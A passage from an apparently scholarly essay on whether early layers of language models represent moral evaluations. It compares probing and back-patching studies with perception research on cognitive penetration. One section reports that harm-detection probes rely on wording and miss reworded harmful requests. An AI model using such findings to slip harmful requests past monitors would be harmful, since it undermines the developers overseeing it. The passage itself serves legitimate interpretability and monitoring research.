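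A stronger control is a set of matched sentences in which no single word settles the verdict. The nurse provides four cases:

| | The drug would relieve the patient's pain | The patient is dangerously allergic to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse gives the drug | good | bad |
| The nurse withholds the drug | bad | good |

Let *x* be +1 if the nurse gives the drug and −1 if she withholds it. Let *y* be +1 if the drug helps and −1 if it harms. The value of the act is the product *xy*.

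Suppose that an early layer holds only the two signs. A linear probe computes a score, *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *c*, and calls the act good if the score is positive. In the two good cases the signs agree, so adding the two scores cancels the *x* and *y* terms and leaves 2*c*, which must be positive. Adding the scores for the two bad cases also leaves 2*c*, which must now be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right. (The score *x* + *y* − 1 gets three, and fails only when the nurse withholds the drug from the allergic patient.)

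A later layer can easily compute the product *xy* with two neurons of a common type. The absolute value of *x* + *y* is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives *xy*. A linear probe after that layer gets all four cases right, and the jump in probe accuracy marks where the network combined the facts.

Products are therefore better test cases than weighted sums, which a linear probe can recover before the network has combined anything. Even with products, a probe in this design can reach 75 per cent accuracy when the layer contains no evaluation. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions that already mix their inputs in complicated ways, so even random weights can make a product readable by chance. Testing the untrained network shows how often that happens. A probe with its own hidden layer would be unsuitable, because it could multiply the signs itself.

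Vision networks raise the same problem in the form it took in the human studies. If photographs of injuries contain more red than photographs of picnics, an early layer that registers colour will seem to register suffering. Researchers can match the images for average brightness and colour, but the two faces show that matching averages is not enough. A classifier trained only on simple image statistics provides a baseline like the lexical one. Scrambled images, which keep much of the colour and contrast but contain no recognisable objects, serve the same purpose as the blurred faces.

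### Shifts of attention

In a 2008 study by Witt and colleagues, golfers who putted well judged the hole to be bigger. In 2011, Cañal-Bruland and colleagues diverted golfers' attention from the hole, either by hiding it during the stroke or by making them putt past the blades of a moving windmill. Success then no longer affected the golfers' estimates of the hole's size. Other experiments show that attended objects can look larger, so good putting may have affected the estimates by drawing attention to the hole.

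Firestone and Scholl compare such shifts of attention with turning off the lights. Both change what people see, but the effect is the same whatever the reason for the change. Firestone and Scholl acknowledge that fewer experiments support this explanation than the other five.

The attention blocks in a transformer give each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the current position. Adding a negative evaluation might increase the weight on "withheld" and decrease it on "allergic". The network would then represent the nurse's motives differently because it drew on different words.

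Researchers can test this more cleanly in a network than in a golfer by recording the attention weights during an ordinary run and imposing them on the steered run. If the representation of the nurse's motives still changes, the vector altered what the network computed from the same mixture of tokens. If the change disappears, the vector worked by redirecting attention. Imposing attention weights puts the network in a state it would not normally enter, so it is best to report the results with and without this step.

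### Memory and recognition: moral words and clothing words

The experiment closest to the question about networks is Gantman and Van Bavel's 2014 study of moral words, *The moral pop-out effect*. A string of letters flashed on a screen, a mask of meaningless symbols replaced it, and participants said whether the letters had formed a word. They recognised moral words such as "illegal" more often than other words such as "limited", though the two lists matched in length and frequency. This advantage appeared only when the words were shown for roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds, which was long enough to see them but too short to recognise them easily. Differences in emotional arousal or in how positive or negative the words were could not explain it.

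Recognising a word requires memory as well as vision. Reading "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to recognise because it makes the related word easier to retrieve from memory. Reading one moral word could have made the others easier to recognise in the same way, since "law", "justice", "crime", "guilty" and "jail" are related to one another, while "steel", "tired" and "house" are not. Firestone and Scholl therefore repeated the experiment with clothing words, such as "robe" and "slippers", and with transport words. Both groups were also easier to recognise. The advantage was 8.6 per cent for clothing, 4.3 per cent for transport and 3.9 per cent for morality.

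Gantman and Van Bavel objected that different processes can produce similar results, and that nobody had randomly assigned participants to the moral and clothing experiments. The first objection is fair, because the clothing result shows only that related words can produce such an effect even when they have nothing to do with morality. But the moral data also contained direct signs of priming, since seeing one moral word improved recognition of later moral words more than it improved recognition of other words.

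Gantman and Van Bavel replied more fully by changing people's motives while keeping the words the same. In *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016), they showed 79 students a poster of 11 wanted men. The poster marked two of the men as arrested for some students and eight for others. Words then appeared for 40 milliseconds. Students who had seen two arrests recognised 61 per cent of moral words and 53 per cent of other words. Those who had seen eight recognised 65 and 62 per cent. In a second experiment, 85 students read about a murderer who either escaped or went to prison. At the ambiguous durations, students recognised moral words more often than other words, by 10 percentage points (79 against 69) if he had escaped and 5 points (71 against 66) if he had gone to prison.

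These results are hard to explain by the relatedness of the words alone, since everyone saw the same lists, but the evidence is weak. In both experiments, the difference between the two groups was close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. In the first, the researchers recruited 40 more students after analysing the first 39, which makes a false positive more likely. Students in that experiment who had seen more injustice recognised slightly fewer moral words, and the gap between moral and other words was wider for them because they did much worse on the other words.

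Gantman and Van Bavel also report that, in the group that saw injustice, the effect appeared on the first trial, before any moral word could have primed another. They call this analysis exploratory. The estimate seems to come from a statistical model of all the trials, with the first trial coded as zero, so priming that began within a few trials and then levelled off could produce the same result.

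They concede that their method cannot fully separate seeing a word from having it readily available in memory. They doubt that memory is the whole explanation, because having a word readily available should help at every duration. But people recognised 90 per cent of words at the longest durations and could barely see them at the shortest, so an effect would have been hard to detect at either. Their own theory is that an unmet need for justice makes related ideas more accessible, which is close to the memory explanation.

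A network can also succeed by recognizing familiar phrases. Its training text contains many phrases, such as "cold-blooded murder", that almost always come with the same verdict, so a probe can be accurate at an early layer that only registers the phrase. As a comparison based on the clothing experiment, researchers can train a second probe to detect sentences about clothing, using the same number of examples and equally related words. If both probes become accurate at the same layer, that result isn't specific to morality. Researchers should also run each sentence in a fresh prompt, since a list of moral examples could prime a language model as it may have primed the students.

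The test sentences need constructions that were absent from the probe's training data, to separate evaluation from stored phrases. For example, researchers could train a probe on sentences in which someone harms a patient directly, then test it on "The nurse made sure that nobody stopped the infusion", where the verdict depends on what the infusion was doing. Splitting the sentences at random isn't enough, because the same phrases then appear in both the training and test sets.

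## Can a late evaluation reach back into early layers?

In theories such as predictive coding, higher levels of the brain send signals down to lower ones, so a judgment could in principle alter the early processing of the same scene. A standard transformer has no such downward connections because of how it updates the residual stream.

Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the residual stream after layer *l* at token position *t*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, write the rule in this form:

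*h*(*l*, *t*) = *h*(*l* − 1, *t*) + *a*(*l*, *t*) + *m*(*l*, *t*)

The attention output *a*(*l*, *t*) depends on *h*(*l* − 1, 1) through *h*(*l* − 1, *t*), the streams after the previous layer at this position and all earlier ones. The MLP output *m*(*l*, *t*) depends on *a*(*l*, *t*) and *h*(*l* − 1, *t*). So everything on the right-hand side is computed from layer *l* − 1, at positions up to *t*. Applying the rule again traces those values to layer *l* − 2, and so on down to the tokens. The activation at layer *l* and position *t* therefore depends only on shallower layers at positions up to *t*.

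### Two tokens and three layers

Suppose a three-layer model reads the two tokens "cruel nurse". At "cruel", each layer uses only the output of the layer below it at that token. At "nurse", layer 1 uses the two raw tokens, layer 2 uses layer 1's outputs at both tokens, and layer 3 uses layer 2's outputs at both tokens.

If the model first evaluates something at layer 2 of "cruel", that evaluation can reach "nurse" only at layer 3. If it first does so at layer 3 of "cruel", the evaluation never reaches "nurse" and affects only the model's prediction of the word after "cruel". So within one forward pass (one run from the tokens to the output), a late evaluation cannot alter early processing, even of later tokens. In networks that take in a whole sentence or picture at once, an evaluation can affect earlier positions as well as later ones, but still only at later layers.

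The restriction is a little odd when a model writes text one token at a time. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that the deep layers have already processed the earlier tokens, but the shallow layers can't use those results for the next one. The restriction does let the model process all positions of a training text in parallel.

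*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes an error by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Told that Fred had taken out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, the model first discussed footwear for a river bank, then said that the bank very probably had a cash machine. If a model settles on "river bank" only at its sixth layer, layers 1 to 5 process all the later words without that information. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but they have the same restriction. Likewise, if a model needs six layers to work out that withholding the drug was kind, layers 1 to 5 process the rest of the story without that evaluation.

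An evaluation could still influence later layers. For example, an evaluation at layer 8 could change how layer 15 represents the nurse's intentions, and that would count as penetration if it met the criteria.

### Copying late activations into early layers

Researchers can add the missing connection from late layers to early ones. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that take two steps, such as completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon, then his spouse as Yoko Ono. They selected questions where a model answered each step correctly on its own but failed to combine them. They then reran each prompt, copying the activation at one token from a later layer into an earlier one, a form of activation patching they called back-patching.

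Across six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, back-patching recovered 32 to 66 per cent of the missed answers, depending on the model and the token. The proposed explanation is that the model identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that hold the fact about his wife have already run, and that back-patching returns the result to those layers.

These percentages are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted an answer as recovered if any combination of source and target layer produced it, and a 32-layer model has about 500 combinations. With that many attempts, some successes could be luck.

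Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, added two controls. They asked Gemma-2-9B questions whose answers depended on an earlier clue, such as whether a "bank" was a geographical feature, and surrounded the clue with unrelated sentences. Back-patching improved the answers, while random changes to the activations helped far less. They also held the copied activation constant through the layers between target and source, so that it received no extra processing. This worked about as well as ordinary back-patching, so the benefit came mainly from having the information in earlier layers.

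Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching differently. They used questions with up to four steps and looked for the first layer at which they could decode each intermediate answer. In Llama 3-8B, the final answer often appeared at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer did at the subject token. Among questions where they could decode both, this happened in 37 per cent of those with two steps and 70 per cent of those with four. By the update rule, layer 4 at the last token can't use information that first arises at layer 6 of an earlier token. So unless the decoding missed an earlier trace of the intermediate answer, the model was not simply working through the steps in order.

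Liu and colleagues propose instead that shallow layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that deeper attention layers select among them. On this account, the model fails when its shallow layers recall the answer too weakly, and back-patching strengthens that recall. This fits the earlier results, but it is their reinterpretation of those results, not a new test of back-patching.

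On either account, shallow layers can use deep results if a researcher supplies them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this with evaluations in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, where they back-patched the image tokens in three models that take both pictures and text. One task was to say whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral, and accuracy on it rose by 2.1, 5.5 and 17.8 percentage points in the three models. Across all five tasks the average gain was 4.6 points, about a third of the gap between pictures and equivalent text. However, whether a scene is sad may be only value-relevant content rather than an evaluation. Back-patching also shows what early layers could do with late information, which they never receive in an ordinary run.

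### Networks with loops

Some networks have a path from late layers to early ones. Fan and colleagues built a Feedback Transformer, which combines the outputs of all layers at each token into one memory vector that every layer can read at later tokens. It tracked a position on a small grid through 100 moves and turns with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for a standard transformer. The disadvantage is that it has to process its training text one token at a time. *Back Attention* (2025) describes a smaller addition, a module that lets lower layers read higher-layer activations from other positions after the ordinary pass.

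Some recurrent designs still don't let a late evaluation reach an early layer. In the Recurrent Transformer of Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), each layer reads its own finished output at earlier tokens, so layer 5 can use what layer 5 computed for the previous token, but not what layer 6 computed.

Looped language models pass the text through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, the best-known family. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times for each token, so layer 3 on the second loop can use what layer 48 computed on the first.

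The comparison with perception depends on the same weights processing the words again, this time with an evaluation already in the stream. One could object that this is really a network of 192 steps with no feedback, since step 51 comes after step 48 and nothing flows backwards. But any recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be redrawn as a longer sequence of steps, so by this standard the brain would have no feedback either.

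A looped model is more like someone looking again if it receives the text again on each loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on this point in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Ouro receives the prompt once. In this design, each loop's output completely replaces the next loop's input (*Rectified Looped Transformer*, 2026), so the second loop has only what the first one kept. Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae receive the prompt again on every loop, so an evaluation from one loop could affect how they process the same evidence on the next.

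Two features of these three models limit that influence. They process the prompt through a few ordinary layers before the loop begins (two in Huginn and eight in Parcae), and feedback never reaches those layers. They also tend to settle into the same state whatever state they start from. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise fifty times as large as the starting state, the output hardly changed. An evaluation present only at the start would probably fade too unless the prompt renewed it on each loop, but a structured state may not behave like random noise.

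There is little evidence so far that feedback changes how these models represent facts. In six of the eight models, the first loop settled 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in the answer, and the later loops mostly strengthened the choice. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that each loop tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model, so a judgment late in one loop could at least come before the early stages of the next. Ouro reportedly becomes safer with more loops, but that result concerns its final answers, and extra computation might explain it.

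*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking could be used to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. A linear probe on the last loop was right 61.5 per cent of the time, and using all four loops gave 60.6 per cent. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2 per cent for a more complex classifier, because the test always showed it the preferred reply first. Kirin took the activations from the end of each loop, so the results can't show whether an evaluation changed the early layers of the next one. A direct test would be to steer the model at the end of the first loop and probe an early layer of the second for the nurse's intentions.

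Looped language models are still small, at about 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that they tend to need much more computation to train than comparable standard models, and that models of this general kind are hard to optimise. Most evidence about values in networks still comes from models without loops.

### Three routes in a standard transformer

A late evaluation can reach early layers if the model writes it down. Once the model has written "cruel", the word becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's written reasoning is the only way for information to get from later to earlier layers while the model generates text. But a single token carries only a little of what the last layer held, and it affects only the tokens that follow, so the activations on the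 original story don't change.

Early layers can also use earlier words that the model has processed only shallowly. Layer 5 at "painkiller" can draw on layer 4's output at "nurse", including any evaluation already there. Lepori and colleagues found that such partly processed context affects the model's answers. Stopping the other tokens from attending to the clue reduced accuracy only when done in roughly the first half of the layers. Some of their prompts stated that a soldier was somebody's grandmother, then asked whether the soldier was a man. Unrelated sentences made the model more likely to get such questions wrong, probably because later tokens drew on "soldier" before the model had combined it with "grandmother". An early negative evaluation of the nurse could influence later words in the same way, before deeper layers had taken the patient's allergy into account.

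The third route is training. After each batch of training text, an algorithm works backwards from the error in the output and adjusts the weights in every layer according to how much they contributed to that error. An early layer's contribution depends on what the later layers do with its results, so over many examples the late layers help to shape the early ones. If predicting how people react to cruelty is easier when layer 3 already marks an act as cruel, training may produce a layer 3 that does so. Fine-tuning can also affect early layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces part of the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to the lower layers.

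In all three cases, only experiments can show whether the represented facts change and whether later layers use the change. The routes differ on the other criteria for penetration:

| Criterion | Rereading its own text | Shallow context | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokens, without the model's own output | No | Yes, if researchers alter an activation and leave the prompt alone | Yes, if researchers run two versions of a model on the same text |
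| Change fits the content of the evaluation | Testable by replacing "cruel" with "kind" | Testable by reversing the steering vector | Testable by training a second model on reversed judgments |
| Single run with fixed weights | No, because each new token needs another pass | Yes | No, because the influence is diachronic |
| Role of attention reported | Needed, because later tokens reach the written word through attention | Needed, because the influence passes between tokens through attention | Needed if training changed which tokens the model attends to |

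Only shallow context can meet every criterion, and it requires an evaluation that arose in the shallow layers. Those layers compute only from the tokens and their own weights, so any evaluation they make of a new sentence depends on what training built into them. In a standard transformer, whether values reach into early processing therefore depends mainly on training.

If changing a late evaluation leaves the early layers unchanged, that doesn't support the view that facts come first, because the same would happen in a model whose early layers were full of evaluations. It is more informative to probe the early layers directly and compare them with those of an untrained network, or to compare versions of one model before and after a stage of training.

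## Do early layers of language models detect moral content or only moral words?

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its OLMo language models at many points in training, starting before the first step, so researchers can compare a trained model's early layers with the same layers untrained. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained moral probes on all 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B at 37 points early in its training. Probes on the early layers did very well when a morally loaded word gave the answer away. Moral distinctions that depend on context were easiest to decode from the middle layers.

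### "Betrayed" and "greeted"

The first test used 240 pairs of closely matched sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The pairs covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the basic areas of morality according to Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, trained a linear probe on 192 pairs and tested it on the other 48.

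*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in the finished model the probe is 94 to 97 per cent accurate in the first four layers and peaks at 99 per cent at layer 12 (counting from 0 to 15). Before training, accuracy averaged only 59 per cent across all layers. This average rose to 94 per cent after 4,000 steps and hardly changed over the next 32,000.

A classifier that only counts words gets 86 per cent of sentences right, so the words alone account for most of the probe's success. On 96 test sentences, probes of the early layers get about 8 to 11 more right than the word counter does.

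The probe could achieve even that lead without the network evaluating anything. A word-counting classifier trained on sentences that contain "betrayed" but not "deceived" has no basis for classifying "deceived". In a trained network, words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors even before the first layer, and averaging the first layer's activations over a sentence probably gives roughly the average of those vectors. The probe can then treat "deceived" like "betrayed" without any information about who deceived whom. A fairer baseline would be a classifier given the network's word vectors before any layer has processed them.

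The lead also disappears in a related model, OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers too but sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small subnetworks in each layer. Its first four layers reached 79 to 86 per cent on the same pairs, no better than the words alone, but its later layers also reached 99 per cent.

The moral sentences include good deeds, such as offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, and these have the same label as betrayals. A perfect probe would therefore detect that a sentence concerns morality, which is value-relevant content, but would not distinguish good from bad.

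In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six moral areas. These probes were also nearly perfect from the first layer, but each had only 16 test sentences, and a probe that gets all 16 right could still have a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. Retraining the probes on random resamples of the data changed their directions slightly more in the first few layers than in layers 6 to 15, which is weak evidence that the early layers hold something less definite.

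### When the verdict depends on context

For a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the main action stays the same and the surrounding words determine whether it is right. There were 50 pairs of each of four kinds:

| What changes | Example | Moral version | Immoral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to … her younger brother | protect | humiliate |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the … stranger | hungry | wealthy |
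| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister … | safe | hurt |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the … prisoner | innocent | guilty |

These labels distinguish good from bad, though some are debatable. For example, a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner has still taken a bribe.

A classifier that only counted words was 63 per cent accurate, while a probe on the finished model's best layer was 86 per cent accurate. To check that the probe had not just memorised the contrasting words, Reblitz-Richardson trained it on three kinds of pair and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of those words. The probe averaged 84.8 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent for the word-counting classifier. The classifier was least accurate on the role pairs, at 57 per cent, but the probe still reached 81 per cent on them after training on the other three kinds.

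This doesn't fully rule out a lexical explanation. "Safe" and "hurt" are mild words, but a network can register from each word alone that one is pleasant and the other isn't. A probe that learned from the motive pairs to associate pleasant words with good acts could apply that rule to the consequence pairs, even though the word-counting classifier could not because it would never have seen the new words.

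The target pairs are better evidence. "Wealthy" is a more pleasant word than "hungry", but giving the last loaf to the wealthy stranger is the worse act. The probe reached at least 0.80 on every kind of pair it had not trained on, so it probably did more than detect pleasant words. It might still have relied on words that often appear in stories about kindness, such as "hungry" and "shivering". Sentences like the four about the nurse, in which every word appears equally often in good and bad acts, would rule that out too.

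The location of the strongest signal matters most for deciding between the two pictures. Once the model had begun to represent these distinctions, they were easiest to decode from layers 8 to 10, about 50 to 60% of the way through the network. In the finished model, the best layer was 7. This suggests that the model combines words into something like a moral evaluation around the middle of the network. However, these layer figures come from the ordinary test, not the stricter one in which the probe had to transfer to a new kind of pair.

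The order in which the probes began to work during training is less informative. Their average accuracy passed 70 per cent at step 1,000 for moral words, 2,000 for positive and negative adjectives, 5,000 for context-dependent morality and 6,000 for grammatical errors. The word-counting classifier's scores on these datasets fall in the same order (0.86, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.59), so the order may only reflect how well the words alone predict the labels, rather than a progression from learning moral words to moral meaning to grammar. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and relies on the transfer result instead.

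An exploratory experiment on a larger model, the 32-layer OLMo-3 7B, is weak evidence that early layers detect moral content. Moral information was easiest to decode at layer 10, but interventions at layer 0 had the largest effect on the output. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model stores moral information in its middle layers and uses it in its early ones, which a standard transformer can't do within a single pass. More plausibly, an intervention at layer 0 changes the words themselves, which affects everything the later layers compute. The experiment also had no control intervention for comparison.

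The evidence about context comes from one small model and 200 handwritten pairs. Reblitz-Richardson had not yet run the context-dependent test on the 7B model, so the signal might be stronger or peak at a different depth in larger models. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) offers some support from a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes for the basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and benevolence, were generally inaccurate in its early layers and improved in the intermediate ones.

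### Fragility and the size of activations

When accuracy is close to 100 per cent at every layer, it can't show whether some layers hold a distinction more securely than others. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured fragility. After training a probe on ordinary activations *h*, the researcher adds random noise *ε* to the test activations and increases its strength *σ* until accuracy falls below 60 per cent. That strength is the layer's critical noise:

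*σ*\* = the smallest tested *σ* for which accuracy on *h* + *ε* is below 0.6, where *ε* ~ N(0, *σ*²)

After 36,000 training steps, the average critical noise for the probe on the 240 pairs was 1.4 in the early layers, 3.0 in the middle layers and 10.0 in the late layers. A high value can mean that the two kinds of sentence lie far apart, or that many dimensions separate them redundantly. The low values in the early layers look like evidence that early moral information is superficial.

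Most of the difference comes from activation size, which grows with depth from roughly 0.13 to 1.0. Noise with *σ* = 1 is almost eight times as large as a typical early activation but about the same size as a late one, so it would disrupt the early probe more even if both layers represented the distinction equally well. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the layers to the same size, the late layers' advantage fell from about seven times to about two. The remaining advantage may also be an artefact, because layers differ in how their activity is spread across dimensions.

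Fragility is safer to use when comparing versions of a model at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson took OLMo-2 1B after 1,000 training steps and fine-tuned one copy on fables and fairy tales, another on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a third on texts by Darwin. The best layer's accuracy on the 240 pairs ended at 74 or 75 per cent in all three, so neither kind of moral text made moral sentences easier to detect than Darwin's texts did.

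The copy trained on moral statements was more fragile than the other two. Its critical noise averaged 5.63, against 7.38 for the fables and 6.94 for Darwin, and 10 of its 16 layers showed weaknesses, against 6 and 7 in the other copies. But its activations were also about 10 per cent smaller. A reanalysis that used a finer measure and corrected for size gave 1.37 for the statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two texts. The correction removed about two thirds of the gap, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference from the fables ran from 0.01 to 0.91. With only one fine-tuning run per text, this is at most a hint that repeating moral rules makes a model's moral distinctions more brittle.

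### Harm probes and the wording of requests

Developers would like to use probes to catch harmful requests, and such probes often look almost perfect in testing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined whether they detect harm itself. They trained classifiers on the activations at a prompt's last token, using one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. They then tested the classifiers on held-out prompts from the same collections (in distribution) and on harmful requests from a new collection (out of distribution). The table gives both accuracies in per cent, in that order:

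| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 / 24.0 | 99.7 / 38.4 | 99.6 / 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 / 23.3 | 99.6 / 31.7 | 99.5 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 / 32.5 | 99.9 / 46.0 | 99.6 / 43.4 |

The new collection contained only harmful requests, so an accuracy of 24 per cent means that the probe missed about three quarters of them. The probes failed badly at every depth, but the middle and last layers did better than the first in every model, by 8 to 18 percentage points, which suggests that those layers depend a little less on wording.

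A much simpler classifier, based on the frequency of single words and short word sequences, reached 84 to 100 per cent when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these cleaned prompts as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent of them as harmless, so they had relied heavily on phrasing. Alarming words also triggered false positives, with the probes flagging 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

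When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96 per cent of prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but that the probes fail to detect it. However, they used the original prompts, which still contained the alarming words and typical phrasing, so the cleaned prompts would have been a better test. The question itself may also have prompted the models to assess harm.

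Some of the probes' failure may come from a badly placed cutoff. A linear probe ranks inputs along a direction, then uses a cutoff to divide them into two classes. Reblitz-Richardson tested the probes for the six moral areas on short dilemmas, including one about a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The authority and loyalty probes classified these at close to chance, but their directions ranked the moral sentence above its neutral partner in more than 95 per cent of pairs. Harm probes might also rank unfamiliar requests better than their accuracy suggests.

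A probe can miss moral information that a layer contains if its training examples include an easier cue. In the harm data, that cue was vocabulary and phrasing, which separated the two classes. The context-dependent pairs removed many of these differences, and a probe trained on those pairs did transfer to new constructions. The best reading of both results is that probes succeed on early layers largely by detecting words, while the middle layers hold some information about whether an act is good or bad in context.

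The same caution applies to features that look moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish moral prompts, which ended in "is morally", from neutral ones, which ended in phrases such as "is typically". At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, they found 91 such features, with an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. These features mostly detected the word "morally". When the researchers swapped the last words, the average rose to 0.096 on neutral prompts that now ended in "morally" and fell to 0.007 on moral prompts that now ended in "typically".

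### Is "betrayed" already an evaluation?

Even if the early success is lexical, it may still involve values, because many moral words seem to be evaluative in themselves. Philosophers distinguish thin concepts, such as *good* and *wrong*, from thick ones, such as *cruel*, *selfish* and *tactful*, which combine evaluation with description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of calling an act selfish, which evaluates it as bad in some way but also implies that the person put herself first. "Betrayed" seems to work similarly, since it describes a breach of trust and normally condemns it. If the condemnation is part of the word's meaning, a layer that represents the meaning of "betrayed" already represents an evaluation.

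Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation conveyed by a word like "lewd" is part of its meaning. According to Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, the standard view is that it is. The alternative is that people merely use such words to convey evaluations. Someone might prefer the alternative because a person who rejects the sexual morality behind "lewd" can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without thinking it bad in any way.

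Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some descriptions are enough to establish an evaluation. In her example, anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning would commit people to condemnations they reject. If Foot is right, there may be no sharp line between representing the facts and judging them. Even so, a network may need further steps to reach the judgment. For example, 37 × 43 = 1,591 follows from the meanings of the numbers and the multiplication sign, but a layer can represent 37 and 43 without representing their product.

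A better test for a network is therefore whether thick words share an evaluative component. If an early layer represents badness, its representations of "cruel", "rude" and "selfish" should share a feature that those of "kind", "tactful" and "generous" lack. A researcher could check this by training a probe to distinguish "cruel" from "kind" and testing it on "rude" and "tactful".

The six moral probes provide a partial test. Reblitz-Richardson measured how closely their directions aligned, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.26 at layer 7, compared with 0.01 for six probes of non-moral properties such as tense and topic. It was already 0.22 at layer 0, though directions there are less reliable. The moral probes therefore share something, but they were not trained to detect badness, since each groups good deeds with bad ones. They may share moral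 relevance or just emotional charge, which the comparison did not exclude.

*Negative Before Positive* (2026) is more relevant to badness because it compares good news with bad. In three models, early and late layers differed in how they processed the two. The pattern recurred across academic, career and personal news, so the vocabulary of any one topic can't explain it. But each topic has its own evaluative words, such as "accepted" and "rejected" for academic news, and the models could still be responding to those.

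Suppose early layers mark "betrayed" as bad. A nurse who betrays a gang that has been stealing painkillers from patients does the right thing, but the word would still get the same mark, because early layers assign it before the model takes in the rest of the sentence. The mark would support the modest version of the second picture, but it would not be an evaluation of what the nurse did.

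## How does evaluation change from early to late layers?

The most detailed evidence on how evaluation changes after the early layers comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues traced emotion concepts through the network. An emotion concept is the model's representation of an emotion such as fear, whether the user, a character in a story or the assistant has it. Emotions involve evaluation, since fearing something partly means seeing it as dangerous and feeling guilty about an act partly means seeing it as wrong.

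### Making the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

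The researchers then ran the stories through the model. At each layer, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let *m*(*e*) be the average for emotion *e*, and *m* the average over all emotions. The difference *d*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − *m* is a first version of the emotion's vector. To clean it, much as Berg and Kaiser did for valence, they removed the part that lay along the directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on that accounted for half of the variation among neutral dialogues:

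*v*(*e*) = *d*(*e*) − Σₖ (*d*(*e*) · *u*ₖ) *u*ₖ

Projecting a token's activation onto *v*(*e*) gives its score for that emotion.

The 171 vectors form a plausible map of emotions. The direction along which they vary most runs from fear to joy and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The map stays much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that word embeddings, which represent only the meanings of individual words, would give a similar map, so this stability may not be evidence of evaluation throughout the network.

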